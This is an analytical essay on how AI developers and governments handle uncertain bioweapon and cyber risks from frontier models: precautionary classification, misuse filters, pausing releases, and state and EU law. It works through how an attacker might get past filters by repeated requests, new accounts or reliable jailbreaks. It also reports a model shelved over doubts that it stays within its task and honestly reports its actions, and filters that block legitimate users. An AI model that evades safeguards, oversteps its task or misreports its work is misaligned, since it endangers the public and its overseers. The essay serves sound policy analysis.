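Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a package of protections it calls ASL-3, although its tests had not shown that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate software for its user. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but classified it as High. Both companies put their models on sale immediately, with extra safeguards.

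Under the usual rule, somebody has to show that a model is dangerous before its developer acts. Precautionary classification reverses this, so the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold or else treat it as if it were above. An invented example with 100 models, ten of them dangerous, illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of this reversal.

| | Tests show danger | Tests are inconclusive | Tests show safety |
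| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 dangerous models | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 90 harmless models | 0 | 45 | 45 |

A developer that waits for proof protects the public from three of the ten dangerous models and releases the other seven with ordinary safeguards. A precautionary developer catches all ten, but also treats 45 harmless models as dangerous. If the precaution is a filter that adds a few per cent to the cost of serving users, most people would accept 45 false alarms to avoid seven mistakes. Withholding all 52 inconclusive models is a far greater loss, because it keeps the 45 harmless ones off the market. The decisions on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent are therefore good precedents for adding safeguards under uncertainty, but not for withholding models.

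The classification also becomes less informative as models improve, because fewer of them can be shown to be safe. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, treats the threshold for help with non-novel weapons as reached and the one for novel weapons as not yet reached. The lower threshold now works as a standing requirement for safeguards on Anthropic's leading models. The upper threshold is harder to decide, and the burden of proof matters more there, because "not reached" could mean either that the model tested well below the threshold or that nobody could show it was above it.

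A developer that accepts that a model is dangerous must still decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry bear this burden as well. At the lower threshold, it says, a developer should make a strong argument that its products or stolen weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee that it will against attackers who keep adapting.

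### When safeguards can replace withholding

Whether filters and account bans can replace withholding a model depends heavily on how many answers an attacker needs. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, and each blocked request has a 10% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker who needs one answer has about a one in three chance of getting it before the ban, while one who needs 20 answers from the same account has less than a one in a billion chance.

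That second figure greatly understates the risk, because a banned user can open another account, as the researchers' platform did within days of Anthropic's ban. If nothing stopped the attacker from coming back, getting the 20 answers would take about 400 requests and 38 banned accounts, which is tedious but possible. The company would also have 380 blocked requests to notice, if it could tell they came from one person. A reliable jailbreak, a trick that gets past the filter nearly every time, would do more damage because the attacker would need hardly more than 20 requests and would set off few alarms.

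Much of the work on safeguards therefore consists of finding jailbreaks before attackers do. Anthropic pays outsiders to report them through a bug bounty. In February 2026 it set a goal to build an internal method that would match the bounty's hundreds of participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The company judged its own success, and the comparison measures how well it can attack its filters but not how many jailbreaks remain.

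Filters offer no protection if someone steals the model's weights, so a developer that relies on filters also has to keep the weights secure. Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft at the lower threshold, and security good enough to defeat well-funded and well-staffed attackers at the upper one.

A developer can release a model while withholding some of its abilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, the level above High, and began releasing it within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic had already divided its own model in a similar way, into Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Selling a model without one of its functions works well if that function can be separated from the rest, but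 hacking is only partly separable.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Developers' published policies used to call for withholding a model if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect shortly before the release of Claude Opus 4, describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. A footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another leading developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures.

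Anthropic gave up this qualified commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, but it promises to stay in line with them where it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

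Anthropic's own plans are close to its recommendations for developers on non-novel weapons, but differ more on novel ones. If a model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to withstand even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. It may do more but hasn't committed to it.

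Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one stops to build safeguards while others carry on without them, it argues, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is the added-risk argument applied to a company's promises. Like the original, it can justify going ahead when an equally capable and less careful rival is about to release, but it is much less persuasive when the company is ahead of all its rivals, as Anthropic believed it was with Mythos Preview. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" when it rewrote the policy.

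The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaints, which include the loss of these unilateral commitments. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including aggressive filtering of biology questions and the delay of Mythos. thezvi accepts that they cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The Mythos delay came after the rewrite, so dropping the promise didn't stop the company from withholding a model, but customers, rivals and the public lost the ability to predict that it would.

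The new policy relies more on published risk reports. These are supposed to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and Anthropic aims to have outside experts review them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi values the reports he has seen, partly because they reveal things that embarrass the companies. But he doubts that anyone could write reporting requirements that a less willing company would find hard to game. His point applies to thresholds too, since a developer that writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results can usually find a reading that permits the release.

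### Delays for other reasons

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it was worried about what the model might do without being asked. The experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* discuss whether the model stays within the limits of its task and accurately reports what it has done. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, compared releasing it to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. These concerns don't depend on a malicious user, so the objections about laboratory skill and materials don't apply to them.

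Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 can be misread because it covered three delays with different causes. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the six-week delay applies to the public release. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports the three delays separately, and the passages of Amodei's essay that Johnson quotes support CNA's version.

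| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Reason | Connection with misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early training of the next model | From November to January, at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment | Indirect, since a thief could misuse stolen weights |
| Full use of a frontier model by its own staff | No period given | More testing, monitoring and control | Little, since the public had no access |
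| General release of new frontier models | Until the misuse filters improve | The filters fell short of what more capable models require | Direct |

Amodei didn't say which kind of misuse the filters had failed to stop, so the paused release isn't evidence about bioweapons specifically. It does show that a company that relies on safeguards can find them inadequate and hold a product back. Less than two months earlier, the company had announced that its jailbreak testing was better than expected. The pause applied to general release, so the company could still offer models to selected customers.

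Amodei says the training delay was not a response to any incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and that it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Those fixes matter because filters and closed weights depend heavily on keeping intruders out of those systems.

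Another threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns how fast AI improves itself. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. Anthropic acted on a forecast here, whereas with Claude Opus 4 it acted because its tests couldn't rule out a present danger.

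### Mistakes in both directions

A developer that is too cautious blocks useful research. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told the Financial Times that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine (report carried by the Irish Times). A filter based on a question's subject will therefore block both harmful and useful work. Fable sends most requests about biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

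Because attackers are so rare, a filter can block far more legitimate users than attackers. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology and ten of them want to make a weapon. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly stops 2% of everyone else will block about 20,000 legitimate users, or more than 2,000 for each attacker it catches. That could still be worth it if an older model answers most of their questions nearly as well, but it is harder to defend if they needed the new model's ability, which is presumably why they were using it.

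Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all try to reduce what legitimate users lose from restrictions by running trusted access programmes, which give vetted users abilities that the public doesn't get. Amodei wants to build on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already have for handling dangerous material. That should suit a large drug company, but it would help a student or a small laboratory without a compliance department less. It also treats an employer's reputation as evidence that each employee can be trusted. Many biosecurity experts worry most about the rare malicious insider, who would pass such a check.

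Some of the harm from delaying a model falls on patients. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Nobody can identify the patients who die because a model was released six months late, so this harm is easy to overlook.

Delaying a release achieves less when rivals have similar models. Amodei estimates that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that American and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months apart. A six-week delay is a substantial part of the shorter gap. If a competitor with weaker filters releases an equally capable model in the meantime, the cautious company loses customers while protecting the public for only a few weeks. But Amodei also thinks restraint can spread, because companies compete for staff who care about it. When recruits choose Anthropic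 for a particular safety practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in adopting it.

Releasing a model too soon could also set research back. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says there is no scientific consensus yet on how much risk AI poses in biology, but he fears that a single "screw-up" would destroy the public's remaining trust in science and medicine, and that rebuilding it would take years. If he is right, even scientists who resent the filters have a reason to want them to work.

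The company deciding whether to release a model bears only part of the harm from either wrong decision. It loses sales by withholding a harmless model, but most of the deaths would fall on other people if it released a dangerous one. This gives it a reason to lean towards release, even when its managers are sincere. Scripps News notes that Anthropic now also has Wall Street's expectations to manage, after its stock market debut on 19 November, when it was valued at $2 trillion. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

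## How governments weigh the same dispute

A company can keep its idea of acceptable risk vague because it writes and interprets its own policy. A government that wants to bind companies has to decide how likely a catastrophe must be before a rule applies, what baseline to compare a model's help against, and who must prove that the model is dangerous or safe. American and European officials have answered these questions differently, though few of their rules forbid a release outright.

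### The American decision to monitor open weights

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of whether the government should restrict open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out in the future.

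The agency counted only the risk that open weights added beyond what closed models, search engines and other technologies already posed. When the question was whether to restrict a future model, the risk also had to exceed that of the open-weight models already in circulation. A new model that helped attackers far more than a search engine would not count as adding risk if last year's open model helped them as much. But the agency warned that the existence of other unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish one more.

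NTIA accepted part of the objection about laboratory skill. It noted that design information may not be the highest barrier to a weapon, because making one also takes expertise and equipment. It also found that no model of the time gave more help with such weapons than the internet did. Anthropic's later trials showed large gains in written plans, so the finding is out of date there, but nobody has shown a comparable gain in a laboratory.

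Under a policy of monitoring, developers may publish model weights until someone finds evidence of danger. NTIA recognized that this evidence may appear only after the weights are public, so it wanted officials to watch the leading closed models and use the time before open ones caught up, which it called the "policymaking runway". That time can be short. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after OpenAI previewed it. Congress rarely passes legislation that quickly, so the plan depends on officials having thresholds and responses ready beforehand. NTIA recommended preparing them in advance, but admitted that the government lacked the capacity to respond to many of the risks.

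President Trump has since rescinded the order that commissioned the study, and states have passed laws of their own.

### California and information that is already public

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Most of the law depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or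 serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The definition sets no probability threshold. In an interview with Cybersecurity Law Report for *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, discussed the same two adjectives, "foreseeable" and "material", in New York's law. He thinks they let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable, so that nobody has to "catastrophize". Lawyers might disagree about whether the added epidemic risk that Righetti estimates is material or speculative.

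A written answer could count as expert-level help even if the person who receives it can't carry it out. But the developer must also judge whether that help creates a material risk of casualties, and a company that believes beginners lack the laboratory skill to succeed has grounds to conclude that it doesn't.

The law excludes information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). An analysis for the California Legislature lists this exclusion among the amendments to the bill. The exclusion gives legal force to the complaint that early studies treated chatbot answers as dangerous even though anyone could have found the same information online.

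The exclusion is narrower than it looks. It covers information, but much of Amodei's concern is that a model could help someone with problems as they arise. A published protocol doesn't explain why a particular person's culture died. Even for plain facts, it is debatable whether "substantially similar form" applies when the pieces are scattered across fifty papers and the model assembles them. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting the synthesis on request and searching for the pieces, probably without success.

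The other limit is that the baseline of public sources leaves out other AI models, so a developer can't use the exclusion by showing that a rival's open-weight model already gives the same answer. This stops twenty developers from each using the exclusion while adding 5% to the last one's total. But once somebody posts a chatbot's answer on an ordinary website, a developer could argue that the information now has a public source that isn't a model.

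These rules don't prevent a developer from releasing a model. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its thresholds and safeguards, follow it, and publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, so the law still covers models withheld from the public. To prove a violation, the state must show that the company failed to publish what was required, misled people or departed from its own framework. Neither the state nor the company has to show whether the model was safe.

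### The ban that New York dropped

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hochul signed on condition that legislators amend it, and the final version, signed on 27 March 2026, omits the prohibition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

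| | Original RAISE Act | Final RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No prohibition |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

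The removed prohibition would have required a judgement about whether a risk was unreasonable, which California's law avoids. That judgement normally involves weighing the risk against the benefits and the available precautions, so a court might eventually have had to decide whether a model's medical uses outweighed a small chance of an epidemic. The original bill, in the New York State Senate's text, also required developers to describe how they would test whether someone could misuse the model, modify it or combine it with other software. Developers of open-weight models would have found this requirement hard to meet because anyone can modify the weights.

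The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, along with the exclusion for public information. The amended law adds a different prohibition, under which a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement about its ownership and contacts and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This prohibition applies even to harmless models, and no clause forbids a developer that has met these requirements from releasing a dangerous one.

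In both states, a large developer can face a penalty for violating its own published framework, which gives companies' promises some legal weight. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Even if these laws had been in force for years, Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause with an explanation much like the one it gave.

### Risk scenarios and acceptance criteria in the EU

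The European Union comes closest to making developers defend their decisions before release. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission describes the accompanying *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. Independent experts drafted the Code, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security.

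A company that follows this chapter has to support its misuse scenarios with analysis. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company develops risk scenarios, models how each might unfold after release, and uses the results to design its tests. It then estimates the probability and severity of each risk and compares the estimate with acceptance criteria, which it must set in advance as measurable tiers. The law firm BCLP adds that the company must send the EU's AI Office a report on this work before it puts the model on the market, and that possible safeguards include filtering the training data and releasing the model in stages.

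This procedure would expose a scenario that skips the steps between a chatbot's answer and an epidemic, because the company has to model them. The company must also estimate how probable the harm is, which California does not require. But the estimate will rest on guesses like Righetti's, and the company chooses the tiers. A cautious developer might set a tier at useful planning help for a science graduate, while a less cautious one could wait for proof that graduates succeed in a laboratory.

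The Code also allows comparison with earlier models. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a template for company policies that draws mainly on the Code and includes a heading for "similarly safe or safer models". Comparison with a model already judged safe is stricter than comparison with whatever attackers can download, because a developer can't justify a dangerous release by pointing to somebody else's. But if "similarly" allows each model to be slightly riskier than the one before, risk could still rise over a long series of comparisons.

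### What each rule would require of the same model

Suppose a large American company has finished a closed model. In a trial of written weapons plans, people using the model score 60% and people using a search engine score 35%. In a laboratory trial, 5 of the 80 people in each group succeed. The company wants to sell the model in California, New York and Europe.

| Rule | Could it prevent the release? | What the company would have to decide or do |
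| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | No | Judge whether the help creates a material risk, and publish a summary of the assessment |
| Original RAISE Act | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | Be ready to defend the release as reasonable |
| Final RAISE Act | No | Much the same as in California, plus the ownership filing |
| EU Code | Yes, if the estimated risk exceeds the company's own criteria | Model the scenario, estimate the risk, and report to the AI Office before the release |

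The NTIA's test isn't in the table because the agency considered only open weights. If the company had published this model's weights, the agency would have asked whether existing open models gave similar help. Based on the evidence available in 2024, it would have opposed a restriction.

In California, the company would first ask why the plans improved. If the model merely found public documents faster, the exclusion probably applies. If it corrected mistakes and combined the information, the exclusion is doubtful, and the company would have to rely on the laboratory result. But a trial of this size, like the 2025 trial in Cambridge, would probably miss even a doubling of the odds of success, so equal numbers of successes don't show that the model gives no help. A company that reported "no laboratory uplift" without mentioning this would be close to misleading its readers.

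In Europe, the 25-point gain could lead to more safeguards or a delay if the tier is based on planning, but the same model would pass if the tier is based on laboratory success.

### Proposals for a power to block releases

Amodei supported the state laws, but in June 2026 he argued that disclosure was no longer enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares advanced models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. These testers could be officials or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. After testing, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

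Amodei says he favoured disclosure earlier because nobody knew which tests would matter. He thinks a fixed list of rules can make a company spend 95% of its effort on requirements that turn out to matter very little, while missing the largest risks. Claude Mythos Preview changed his mind, and he regards it as proof that models are now strategically important tools. This evidence concerns software, where a model can do most of the work itself. He says only that biological risks "may soon follow", so the case for including them in a power to block models still depends on the disputed claim that someone could turn a model's advice into a weapon.

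The aircraft comparison also works only if a test can show whether the product is safe. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks, but no lawful test of an AI model can go as far as making a weapon. A government examiner would therefore get the same inconclusive results as the company, and the rule for inconclusive results would decide most cases. Amodei describes the government's power to block models in two ways. He first writes that the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the list of proposals that follows, he writes that the government may block a model if it determines that the risks are unacceptable, which puts the burden on the government.

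In the earlier hypothetical example of 100 models, the government would block 55 if developers had to prove their models were safe, but only three if the government had to prove they were dangerous.

Adler, who led work on dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, gave a different argument for mandatory testing a year earlier. When testing is voluntary, a company that delays a release to test more carefully may lose customers to one that doesn't. He suggested a minimum testing period for the most advanced models, which would slow every covered company equally without requiring officials to decide how much risk is acceptable. He conceded that few people want to use biological weapons and that materials might be a bigger obstacle than Anthropic believed, but he thought it unwise to count on either.

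### Who would benefit from a blocking power

Critics of such proposals suspect regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. Ottenheimer had already made this charge against Project Glasswing. A blocking power would understandably attract the same charge, since Anthropic drafted a legislative proposal to accompany Amodei's essay and intends to spend substantial money supporting it.

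Part of the charge is about cost. If testing cost $5 million per model, the expense would be negligible for a company with $30 billion in revenue but would take a tenth of the revenue of one with $50 million. Thresholds can largely solve this. The original RAISE Act covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, so testing would have added less than 5% to that cost. The final state laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But this leaves a gap, because a small company that released the weights of a very capable model would only have to publish a basic report. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

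The charge is harder to answer when it concerns open models. A company can't control how its model is used after publishing the weights, so a regulator who applied the same standard to open and closed models would block open ones more often. Some of that difference is justified, because the risk is greater. But blocking open models would also remove competitors that offer something the large companies don't. NTIA valued open weights partly because they take control of the market away from a few large developers, and it warned that restrictions could push investment and talent abroad. Some commenters on its study argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

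Amodei wants protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which would guard against officials punishing companies they dislike. His list doesn't distinguish open from closed models and includes no separate protection against rules that favour incumbents. Testing closed models with their filters under sustained attack would partly remedy this, because developers couldn't take credit for safeguards that a determined user can bypass.

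A government also cannot block releases by companies outside its jurisdiction. If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model, Americans can download them whatever the US government decides. Adler therefore thinks domestic testing has to lead to international agreements and cites the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent.

### Controls where the physical obstacles lie

If the real obstacles to a biological attack are physical, a government could strengthen those obstacles and worry less about who can ask an AI model which questions. The leading proposal is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and, when it finds a match, checks who the customer is and what the research is for.

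Screening DNA orders is much more practical than controlling models. It works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from Claude, a foreign open-weight model or a library, so nobody has to measure uplift. It also inconveniences fewer people, because far more people ask chatbots about biology than buy DNA. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that the "vast majority" of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Batalis agreed that closing basic gaps in biosecurity would achieve the most for the effort.

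The United States had not closed this gap in early 2026. The Biden administration had required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, starting in April 2025. Trump replaced that order with one that would have extended the requirement to researchers without federal funding, but the deadline for writing the new framework passed without one. According to Transformer, no American law then required anyone to screen. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had just introduced a bipartisan bill to change this.

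Screening has gaps too. It can't stop someone who obtains an organism from nature, an insider whose order looks legitimate, or a chemical attack. AI may also help people evade screening. When Anthropic tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, the models could design DNA that worked or DNA that escaped screening, but none could reliably design DNA that did both. That result was reassuring about the models of February 2026, but it gives governments a reason to watch for this ability in later ones.

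Federal control of the models themselves remained mostly voluntary as well. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a system in September in which AI companies voluntarily consulted officials about risks, and reports growing calls for compulsory review, perhaps by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or would within two to three years. These are informed opinions and don't establish how large the increase is. The White House had urged Congress in March to override state AI laws, according to Cooley. If Congress did so without replacing them, even the duty to publish a risk assessment would disappear.

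Most people who want model controls also want DNA screening, because each can catch attackers the other misses. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack, filters on AI models would stop half of them, and screening would stop 80%. If the two work independently, 10 get past both, compared with 20 for screening alone. But if the 20 who get past screening are trained biologists who don't need AI help, the filters stop none of them and all 20 still get through. The value of adding model controls to screening therefore depends on how much AI helps skilled people, which is what the published trials have measured least. Computer attacks involve no DNA orders, so stopping them depends more on model controls.
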